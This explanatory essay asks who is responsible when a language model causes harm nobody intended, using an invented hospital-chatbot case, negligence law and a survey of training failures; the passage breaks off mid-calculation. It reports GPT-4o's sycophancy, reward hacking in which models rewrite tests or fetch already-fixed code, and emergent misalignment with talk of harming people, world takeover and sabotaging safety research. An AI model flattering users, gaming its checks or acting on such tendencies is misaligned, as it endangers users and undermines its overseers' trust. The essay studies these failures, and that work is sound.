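# Can an AI model be responsible for harm that nobody intended?

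## The question, the terms and an example

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text, and companies sell them as assistants for office work, coding, schoolwork and medicine. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, chooses an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower during training. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to move that quantity in the chosen direction, so nobody writes the model's behaviour as a list of rules. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use for others, often adapts it with further training. The resulting model mostly does what both organisations hoped, but sometimes it does something neither of them wanted, and occasionally that injures someone.

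Law and moral philosophy have established answers for harm that somebody intended and for harm that somebody should have prevented. Faultless harm is harder, because no one intended it and no one was negligent in failing to prevent it. Familiar causes include freak storms and gentle dogs that bite for the first time. A language model is a stranger cause because it gives advice in fluent sentences, and a person harmed by following that advice may feel that someone, or something, has wronged them. When that feeling is strong but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, which Da Silva (2024) surveys in *Responsibility Gaps*.

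Can the model itself be responsible, then, and if it cannot, who is? A good deal turns on what the word means.

### Five senses of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain said the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart added that the captain was morally responsible for many deaths. *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia article on Anglo-American thought, lists the four senses that Hart drew from the story: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent (2010) expanded the list to six and offered it as a way to resolve disputes.

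An example from Tognazzini's *Responsibility* (2013) shows most of the differences. A guest at a party knocks over the host's vase. The guest has plainly caused the breakage. But a host who comes back from the kitchen and angrily asks who is responsible also wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who is going to pay.

The word "responsible" has five senses that matter for harm done by AI. To cause a harm is to be part of the explanation of how it came about. To be blameworthy for it is to be a fitting target of blame. To be answerable is to owe others an account of one's part in the outcome, whether or not one is to blame. To be liable is to have a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. The fifth sense is having a duty to prevent the next harm, which often comes with a role such as parent, owner or manufacturer. Only this last sense concerns the future, since the other four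 apply to what has already happened.

Writers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* lists at least three rival meanings of "answerability" among philosophers. David Shoemaker's concerns the judgements about reasons that lie behind a person's act. Da Silva describes the practical side of answerability as a duty to explain or apologise, which is close to what an injured person usually wants to hear.

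A dog bite shows how all five differ. Suppose a family in California owns a dog that has never bitten anyone, and it bites the hand of a postal worker delivering a parcel. The dog caused the injury, and so, in a weaker sense, did the owners, who kept it and let it into the yard. But if they had no reason to expect a bite, it is hard to see what to blame them for, and blaming the dog would be confused. The owners are still answerable, because the postal worker can fairly ask them what happened and whether the dog has done this before. If they shut the door in her face, they would wrong her in a new way.

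California's Civil Code, reprinted on the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Veterinary Public Health* page, also makes the owner liable for damages to anyone bitten in a public place or lawfully on private property, regardless of the dog's past or what the owner knew about it. A separate section requires the owner of any dog that has bitten a person to take reasonable steps to remove the danger. As worded, that duty seems to apply even to someone who adopted the dog afterwards and had nothing to do with the bite. After bites on two separate occasions, anyone may go to court, and the court may order the dog removed or even destroyed, whether or not anyone thinks the dog deserves it.

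Different facts would change some of the answers but not others. If the owner had set the dog on the postal worker, the owner would now be to blame, but the claim for damages under the bite statute would be unchanged. If a police dog had bitten a suspect during an arrest, the answer about causation would be the same, but the statute would often protect the police agency from the claim.

The senses of responsibility are partly connected. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, argues that moral responsibility always rests on some causal part in the outcome, if "causal" is read broadly enough to cover the person who gave the order. It also connects role to blame, since a laboratory scientist whose job includes checking the glassware can be blamed if she never checked it.

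### The control and knowledge conditions

Someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. Much recent philosophy follows P. F. Strawson, who observed in 1962 that we resent an injury done out of contempt in a way that we don't resent the same injury done by accident. On the view that grew out of his essay, a person is blameworthy when that kind of resentment would be fitting, and philosophers disagree about what makes it fitting.

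Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility. The control condition requires that the agent had suitable control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what might happen. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds both conditions at the centre of Hart's work and traces them back at least to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) splits the control condition in two, requiring that the person had some influence on the outcome and was free to choose.

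*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems he must have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what its consequences might be, and that he could have done something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was unaware of the first three.

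Philosophers disagree about how detailed the awareness of consequences must be. Some hold that John must have thought Mary might break her arm, while others hold that it is enough if he thought someone might get hurt. The dispute matters for AI because a company can know that its model sometimes gives bad advice without knowing what that advice will be.

Ignorance does not always excuse, because a person can be to blame for being ignorant. Perhaps John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign warning that the button starts the treadmill. Michael Zimmerman and several other philosophers argue that people cannot choose their beliefs at will, so blame for ignorance must be traced to some earlier act, such as throwing away the booklet. But they think that act is blameworthy only if John knew at the time that it was wrong. If he did not, the blame must be traced to a still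 earlier act, and so on back to one that he knew was wrong. This argument would excuse many careless people. Critics answer with cases like the babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food. The danger never crosses her mind, but most people would blame her anyway.

Control also raises a question about timing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control during the seizure, but knew one was possible, weighed that risk against the wish to drive, and got into the car. The chapter concludes that lack of control at the moment of harm does not excuse someone who knowingly took the risk. One could equally say that the driver had control earlier. On either description, the decision to drive is the one to examine, and the matching decision for a machine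 that acts by itself is the decision to release it.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Tort law lets injured people claim compensation. In *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, Henderson and Twerski (2001) count exactly two states of mind as intent in this area of law. Either the actor desires the consequence, or the actor believes it is certain to follow and acts anyway. A burglar who smashes a shop window to reach the till intends to break the glass, even if he would rather not, because he believes it is certain to break.

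Intent here concerns the consequences of an act, not the act itself. Someone can throw a rock voluntarily without intending to hit the tree it strikes. Likewise, a company can release a model deliberately without intending any particular reply among the millions the model will write.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, has the standard definitions of the two lesser mental states, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both definitions require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Civil law sets a lower standard for negligence, which is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable harm. This civil sense is the one that matters for most claims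 over a faulty product or service.

The example of John and the treadmill can illustrate the whole range, from intended to faultless harm. If John presses the button because he wants Mary to fall, he intends the harm. If he knows that someone may well be standing there but doesn't bother to look before pressing it, he is reckless. If he misses a warning sign that a reasonable person would have read, he is negligent. And if there is no sign and the button looks just like the building's light switches, Mary's broken arm is a faultless harm.

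Under the Code, proof of recklessness also counts as proof of negligence, so a person who was not negligent was not reckless either. Henderson and Twerski warn, however, against reading tort law as a neat ranking of guilt. A passer-by who sets a stranger's broken arm without consent, meaning only to help, has on the face of it committed an intentional tort. Some rules, such as the dog-bite statute, require people to pay regardless of their state of mind, which lawyers call strict liability.

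### The hospital case

The case that follows is invented, with round numbers.

A developer trains a general-purpose language model. A software company, the deployer, adapts it to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The company collects patients' ratings of the model's answers and trains the model further, with higher ratings as the objective. It sells the resulting assistant to a hospital group, with a standing warning that patients should ask a doctor. The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month.

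Before release, the deployer paid clinicians $5 a conversation to grade 5,000 test conversations, a bill of $25,000. They found nothing wrong.

Training on ratings had nevertheless left the assistant with a rare fault. In about one in 50,000 conversations, it agrees with a patient who wants to stop taking a drug they need. About one in 1,000 of these answers leads to a serious injury, at a cost of $2 million. One day a patient tells the assistant they want to stop taking their blood thinner, a drug that makes dangerous clots less likely. The assistant agrees, and the patient stops taking the drug and has a stroke.

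| Over one year | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 × 12 | 2,400,000 |
| Bad answers | 2,400,000 ÷ 50,000 | 48 |
| Serious injuries | 48 ÷ 1,000 | 0.048 |
| Expected harm | 0.048 × $2,000,000 | $96,000 |

An average of 0.048 injuries a year means one about every 21 years. The expected harm is four cents per conversation, or $2,000 per bad answer. In nearly every year serious injury costs nothing, and in the year of the stroke it costs $2 million, although the developer and the deployer behaved no differently that year. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of something outside that person's control.

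On the day of release, nobody at the developer, the deployer or the hospital group knew these rates, or even that the fault existed. Anyone judging the case has to distinguish what was true of the assistant from what these people knew about it or could have found out with reasonable effort.

### The order of the questions

It helps to ask the questions in a fixed order, since an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. The first questions are where the assistant's behaviour came from and whether the patient stopped the drug because of it. The next is whether anyone at the three organisations intended the harm, knowingly ran an unjustifiable risk of it or failed to take reasonable care. If someone did, this is an ordinary case of human fault, and the question of the model's responsibility largely disappears.

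Only if that search finds no one to blame do we need to ask whether something else should be blamed, and whether the model could be. If it could not, the people involved may still owe the patient an explanation or an apology, even though the harm was not their fault. Who should pay is a separate question, as the dog's owners found out, and so is who the law at the time would require to pay.

Prevention comes last in the argument because what to change depends on where the behaviour came from. In practice, the hospital group needs to act sooner, because the assistant will keep giving about four bad answers a month until someone corrects it or switches it off.

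## How training produces harmful behaviour that nobody chose

A language model starts out as a program for guessing how a piece of text continues. The developer collects a very large body of writing and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write what the model estimates as P(next token | earlier tokens, θ), the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, the model's internal numbers. At first the parameters are random and the guesses are useless. Training improves the guesses by lowering the average error, L:

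L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, θ)

N is the number of tokens in the training text, log is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up one term for each token. Each term depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "take with water" and the model gave "water" a probability of 0.5, the error for that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. An automatic procedure works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower L, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this on batch after batch of text. Bertina and Shakeri point out that the objective is to match the data, whether or not the data is true. Where the text repeats a popular mistake about medicine, predicting the mistake lowers the error.

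Two further steps turn this program into an assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, uses good answers written by people or by other models. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and the parameters shift so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The objective is now a quantity to raise, the expected reward J:

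J(θ) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × R(x, y)

The prompt is x, a possible reply is y, and R is the reward for that reply. The sum runs over all possible replies, and developers average the result over many prompts. Suppose only two replies are possible, with rewards of 5 and 3. If they are equally probable, the average reward J is 4. If the reply with the higher reward has a probability of 0.9, J is 4.8, so training makes that reply more probable, regardless of why it received the higher reward.

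Developers write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec and bases rewards partly on whether replies follow it. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its replies score well, rather than copying such rules into it, so the finished model may or may not behave as the document describes. People also choose the text, the objective and the rewards, which is why Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, finds human intention at every stage. But many different parameter settings can score about equally well in training and still produce different behaviour elsewhere, and nobody picks among them by hand.

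Training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody chose in at least four ways. The objective may measure a stand-in for what people wanted, or the data may contain patterns that nobody inspected. The model may apply what it learned from a narrow task to other situations. A rare input may also trigger behaviour that nobody tested.

### A stand-in for what people wanted

One of the best-documented cases, which predates today's chatbots, is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people a year.

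The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Health has no single measure, so they trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. (Hilbert says past costs stood in for health, but those were among the inputs.) The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The predictions were good in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score that put patients forward for the programme automatically, Black patients were less healthy, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

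The algorithm did not use race as an input, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' biases as likely reasons. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

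Nobody seems to have intended this. The researchers call cost a reasonable choice of target, and it was standard in the industry. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%.

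Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that the company, Optum, nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many factors besides cost to select patients. That is a fair point about how hospitals used the score, but the study also examined actual enrolment. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. Doctors' judgement had therefore corrected only a small part of the problem.

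With a chatbot, the stand-in is often the user's approval. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI provisionally traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, which is a weighted combination of several signals. OpenAI concluded that the adjustments together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

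Training can favour flattery even when nobody rewards flattery itself. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong, and began a full rollback three days after completing the release. OpenAI had plainly intended user approval to count, but not for the model to flatter users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune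 in 2025 that the company's Model Spec discourages flattery.

In programming tasks the stand-in is usually a set of automatic tests, which a model can pass without doing the work. Scoring well on the training objective in a way its designers did not want is called reward hacking. Models have found ways to do this during training even when developers were looking for loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training its own model, describes tasks in which the model had to repair a software fault and sometimes downloaded a later version that already contained the repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of the training tasks before the run started, but its developers still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code during the run. One public set of exercises had left the correct answers in the stored history of the files.

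### Patterns in the data that nobody inspected

Developers often train a model on the output of a stronger one, and they can't read all of it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested what a small amount of bad training data can do. Their model has to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file holds the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat. The researchers record two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. An attempt counts as a cheat if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

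Researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and followed common practice by keeping only the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it had occasionally cheated, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. A filter that relies on the test does not catch such attempts, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were cheats.

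The team first trained eight models on the puzzle directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat on the filtered examples and ran the reinforcement learning again. Qwen2.5-7B then cheated on 96% of puzzles, while others cheated less and Llama3.1-8B hardly at all. In a further experiment, the team used three small models, kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. Models trained on sets with 10% or 20% cheats began cheating sooner than those trained on sets with 5%.

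This fault was only partly planted. The researchers deliberately left the test open to tampering, and they knew what the filter had let through, but nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. A company using the same filter on work whose true quality it could not calculate would have known only that there were 15,599 passes.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Training on one kind of task can change behaviour on others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a harmless accident of this kind led the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI had rewarded the model for playful language when it used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, and nobody noticed that the reward also favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as elsewhere.

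OpenAI had wanted a playful style in one optional setting, called Nerdy. But during training, mentions of creatures such as goblins rose by almost the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instruction as in replies with it. OpenAI also found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. It suspects a loop in which text produced by one round of training goes into the next.

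In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. When asked unrelated questions, the resulting model sometimes talked of harming people or taking over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained no such talk. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code. It also did not appear after training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

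In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both among the largest. They compared versions of each model trained on insecure code and on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model's secure-code version ended the friendship, while its insecure-code version described tracking the person down with a gun. The behaviour usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions selected afterwards, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

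The researchers then trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the same test. Many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which makes this result less surprising. But seven of the 12 also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness. In all these experiments, the researchers intended the narrow fault and wanted to see how far it would spread.

Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the central result with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did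 so almost every time by the end of training. They then tested the models in other situations, including one where the model is a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

The loopholes in this experiment were deliberate, unlike those in *Avalon-M1* and *MiMo-V2.6*. Together, the studies suggest that the starting conditions for this kind of spread do arise by accident, but neither of those two runs shows that wider misconduct followed.

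One explanation for why training on bad code leads to talk of violence is that the model already contains something like a stock villain. Its first round of training includes a lot of fiction and argument, and to predict what an unpleasant character says next, it needs some internal pattern for such characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies one such pattern, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related patterns in four other models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns, they found recurring stories of villains and domination.

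On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a tendency that the model had already learned from ordinary text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict where it would go wrong afterwards. But the matter isn't settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival explanations, one based on the intention that the training data imply and the other on properties of the training process.

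The idea of implied intention fits the result with teaching material, where the same kind of code did no damage. It also fits another of Jose and Stastny's findings. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. But Jose and Stastny mention that another team saw no benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.

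To make the model safer, the researchers also tried giving it the same message before it learned to cheat, through 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking whenever they asked, so interviewing it would have suggested that the documents had worked. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents.

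### A rare input that nobody tested

Testing can cover only a tiny share of what people might type. Hilbert cites an estimate of about 10^640,000 possible inputs for a single maximum-length prompt to the now-obsolete GPT-4. Most of those would be gibberish, so the number overstates the practical problem. The number of users matters more. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 2 million of the 20 billion messages sent each week. These figures don't measure how many replies were harmful, but they show how often users of a large product raise situations that a test of a few thousand conversations could easily miss.

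A model can also behave well on ordinary inputs and badly on unusual ones. Some of the clearest evidence comes from attempts to repair models that researchers had made misaligned on purpose. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini in which a change to the training prompts cut misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%, but much of the bad behaviour came back when researchers used prompts designed to bring it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three repair methods each reduced misalignment. Some of it remained, but appeared only in particular contexts, including innocent prompts. Such models can pass standard tests, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes, so researchers trying to remove the behaviour could wrongly conclude that they had succeeded.

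### The route in the hospital case

The hospital's assistant went wrong because the deployer wanted good advice about medicines but trained the model on a stand-in for it, patients' ratings. Patients usually rate clear and correct answers highly, but a patient who is tired of a drug and hopes to hear that stopping is fine may prefer a reply that agrees over one that warns them. Reinforcement learning makes pleasing replies more likely, and GPT-4o became flattering for a similar reason.

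The fault went unnoticed because it was rare. The assistant gives its bad answer about once in 50,000 conversations, so the clinicians' 5,000 test conversations would have had about a 10% chance of including one. GPT-4o, by contrast, flattered people in everyday conversation, and OpenAI saw the problem within days.

An investigator who knew none of this could test whether the ratings caused the behaviour, much as OpenAI tracked down the source of the goblins. The investigator would compare two kinds of reply to the same patient's question, one that agrees to stopping the drug and one that sends the patient to a doctor, and check which earned higher ratings. If the agreeing replies did, the ratings are the likely source. Otherwise, the investigator would next examine the training the developer did before the deployer received the model.

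## Checking whether anyone intended the harm or was careless

Tracing the assistant's bad advice to patients' ratings explains the behaviour but doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. To find out, an investigator can list the human decisions that led to the stroke, from the choice of objective to the monitoring after release, and record who made each one. Choi (2024) complains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that most approaches to AI safety concentrate on the systems and overlook the people who design, test and maintain them, and listing the decisions is a simple way to avoid that mistake.

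For each decision, the investigator asks whether the person who made it intended the harm, was reckless or was negligent. The person intended the harm if they wanted it or believed it was certain to follow. They were reckless if they foresaw that it might happen and skipped a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. They were negligent if they skipped such a precaution without foreseeing the harm, but a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen it. If none of these applies, the person was not at fault.

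| Decision in the hospital case | Who made it | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Train a general-purpose model and supply it to other companies | Developer | Did the developer know that the model tended to agree with users, and did it tell the deployer? |
| Use patients' ratings as the objective | Deployer | Did anyone consider that patients might reward agreement? |
| Grade 5,000 test conversations | Deployer | Would a larger test have been worth its cost? |
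| Rely on a standing warning | Deployer | Was a more specific warning possible? |
| Offer the assistant to patients | Hospital group | Did anyone ask how the deployer had trained and tested it? |
| Monitor the assistant after release | Deployer and hospital group | Did anyone review conversations, and could doctors report a bad answer? |

After someone has a stroke, the danger of rewarding agreeable answers looks obvious. Abungu (2026) notes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts try to guard against hindsight bias by asking what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

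Nobody in the hospital case wanted a patient to have a stroke or thought one was certain, and nobody knew about the fault. That rules out intent and probably recklessness. Negligence remains, so the argument will be about what these people should have foreseen and what they should have done about it.

### Hilbert's chain of intentions

Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, has built a general theory of AI accountability on a similar list. He published the theory in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, and has also given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. He accepts that hardly anyone intends a harmful output. But people did intend each decision that made the output possible, so he thinks courts can trace a harm back through those decisions and divide responsibility among the people who made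 them.

He sorts the decisions into five layers. Layer 0 is the choice of objective, which he assigns to investors and the developer. Layer 1 is training, where the developer selects data and shapes the model's behaviour. Layer 2 is deployment, where a company picks the audience, gives the model its instructions and decides whether to add safeguards. Layer 3 is what the user types. Layer 4 is the duty of care after release, when users and operators should notice signs of failure and act on them. One organisation can appear in several layers. The deployer in the hospital case chose an objective, trained the model and sold the result, so it belongs in layers 0, 1 and 2, and also in layer 4 if it kept operating the assistant.

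Hilbert asks three questions at each layer, which he calls attribution, causation and apportionment. Attribution concerns whether a decision was the party's own and exactly what the party intended by it. Causation concerns whether the decision contributed to the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Apportionment concerns how much of the responsibility each party bears. If the parties' contributions can't be separated, Hilbert would follow existing law and hold them liable together.

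Hilbert compares a model to a die to explain how someone can be responsible for a random outcome. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will come up, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result of each roll. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01% and suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the user.

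That figure is too low for the case he describes. The probability of rolling a number named in advance, such as four, five times in a row is (1/6)^5, or about 0.013%. But in Hilbert's example the first roll can be any number, and only the next four have to match it, so the probability is (1/6)^4, or about 0.077%, which is six times as high. The error doesn't affect his reasoning about design, but a user who relied on the warning would be badly misinformed. The maker also has to consider all the dice it sells. If its customers roll a thousand sets of five between them, the chance of at least one damaging streak is about 54%.

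Nobody can calculate a language model's odds by hand, as they can a die's. The deployer could learn how often its assistant gave bad advice only by testing it, and its test missed the fault. Hilbert grades blame by what each party knew or should have known about rare outcomes. With a model, that judgment depends largely on how thoroughly the deployer should have tested it.

Hilbert's appeal to intention is less convincing. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to say you don't intend the means you take to your end. That fits a burglar who breaks a window to reach the till, because he picks the means himself. But the deployer picked only an end, higher ratings, and training produced a means that nobody at the company knew about. A customer who tells a courier to hurry does not intend the courier to run a red light, although the customer may be foolish not to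 think of that risk.

Hilbert partly concedes the point. He writes that liability does not require anyone to have intended a specific output, only that intentional decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. In that case, tracing intentions helps identify whom to question, but whether they are to blame depends on whether the risk was foreseeable. Nearly every accident has deliberate decisions behind it. The family in California chose to keep a dog, and John chose to press the button that started Mary's treadmill.

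Hilbert also argues that the chain of intentions would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not come from any human, which no existing system can do. If he is right, the chain exists in every case, even when everyone involved took all reasonable care. So finding the chain doesn't show that anyone was careless, though it does rebut a company's claim that there is nobody to ask.

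### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and companies to focus on the particular chain of events. In the hospital case, the patient's lawyer could say that anyone could have foreseen a chatbot giving bad medical advice and someone getting hurt. The deployer's lawyer could say that nobody could have foreseen that an assistant with a clean record in 5,000 tests would give a patient an answer it gives once in 50,000 conversations, and that the patient would be taking a blood thinner and then have a stroke. A description between these two is that an assistant trained on patients' ratings agreed with a patient who wanted to stop a drug.

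American courts have no single rule about which description to use. As Abungu explains, foreseeability can come up at three stages of a negligence claim. At the first stage, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, but courts in most states do. Most of those courts look at the particular injury or risk.

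A jury then decides whether the defendant breached that duty. For a breach, the exact injury usually does not have to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. The difference in outcome is a matter of moral luck, and the law treats both drivers as equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

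Finally, the jury considers proximate cause, which is whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail here if the type of injury was unforeseeable or the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A very detailed description of what happened would help a deployer most at this stage.

Abungu wants courts to define foreseeable harm broadly when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care. Judges would treat it as foreseeable that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may physically injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details later. Abungu argues that developers choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand and predict, so they should not escape liability by arguing that the resulting harm was unpredictable.

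This argument is strongest where a more predictable design would have done the job, but often no such design exists. Abungu acknowledges that researchers have so far worked out the inner workings of mainly small networks and simple tasks, with some progress on larger networks. A company that wants software to discuss medicines in ordinary language can't choose a fully transparent model, but it can decide how widely to use an opaque one and what safeguards to add.

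A sensible description of the risk is detailed enough that people would have known what to check. "Someone may get hurt by bad advice" is too general, since it is true of every medical chatbot and a careful deployer could do little about it except cancel the product. A description that includes the blood thinner and the exact odds is too specific, because nobody can foresee every detail of an accident. "The assistant may agree with patients who want to stop a drug" would have been useful. A deployer in 2026 could also have thought of it, since OpenAI had explained the year before how users' approval helped make GPT-4o overly flattering.

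How much harm a company can foresee also depends on how hard it looks, and it may prefer not to look. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the people best placed to discover harmful behaviour in AI systems currently have the least incentive to do so. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits makes this worse by discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If ignorance were a complete defence, companies could avoid blame by not investigating. But no company can test for ever, so there must be a way to decide how much checking is enough.

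### The Learned Hand test

American judges often approach that question with a formula from a case about a barge. The barge broke away from its moorings with nobody on board and sank, and the case reached Judge Learned Hand as the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. Lawyers now write his test as an inequality:

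B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, it is negligent to skip a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Few precautions remove a risk completely, though, so *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) compares a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected harm. A deployer owes its users a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it would avert on average.

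The hospital case has the numbers needed to try this out. With one bad answer in every 50,000 conversations, the chance that a test of n conversations includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n

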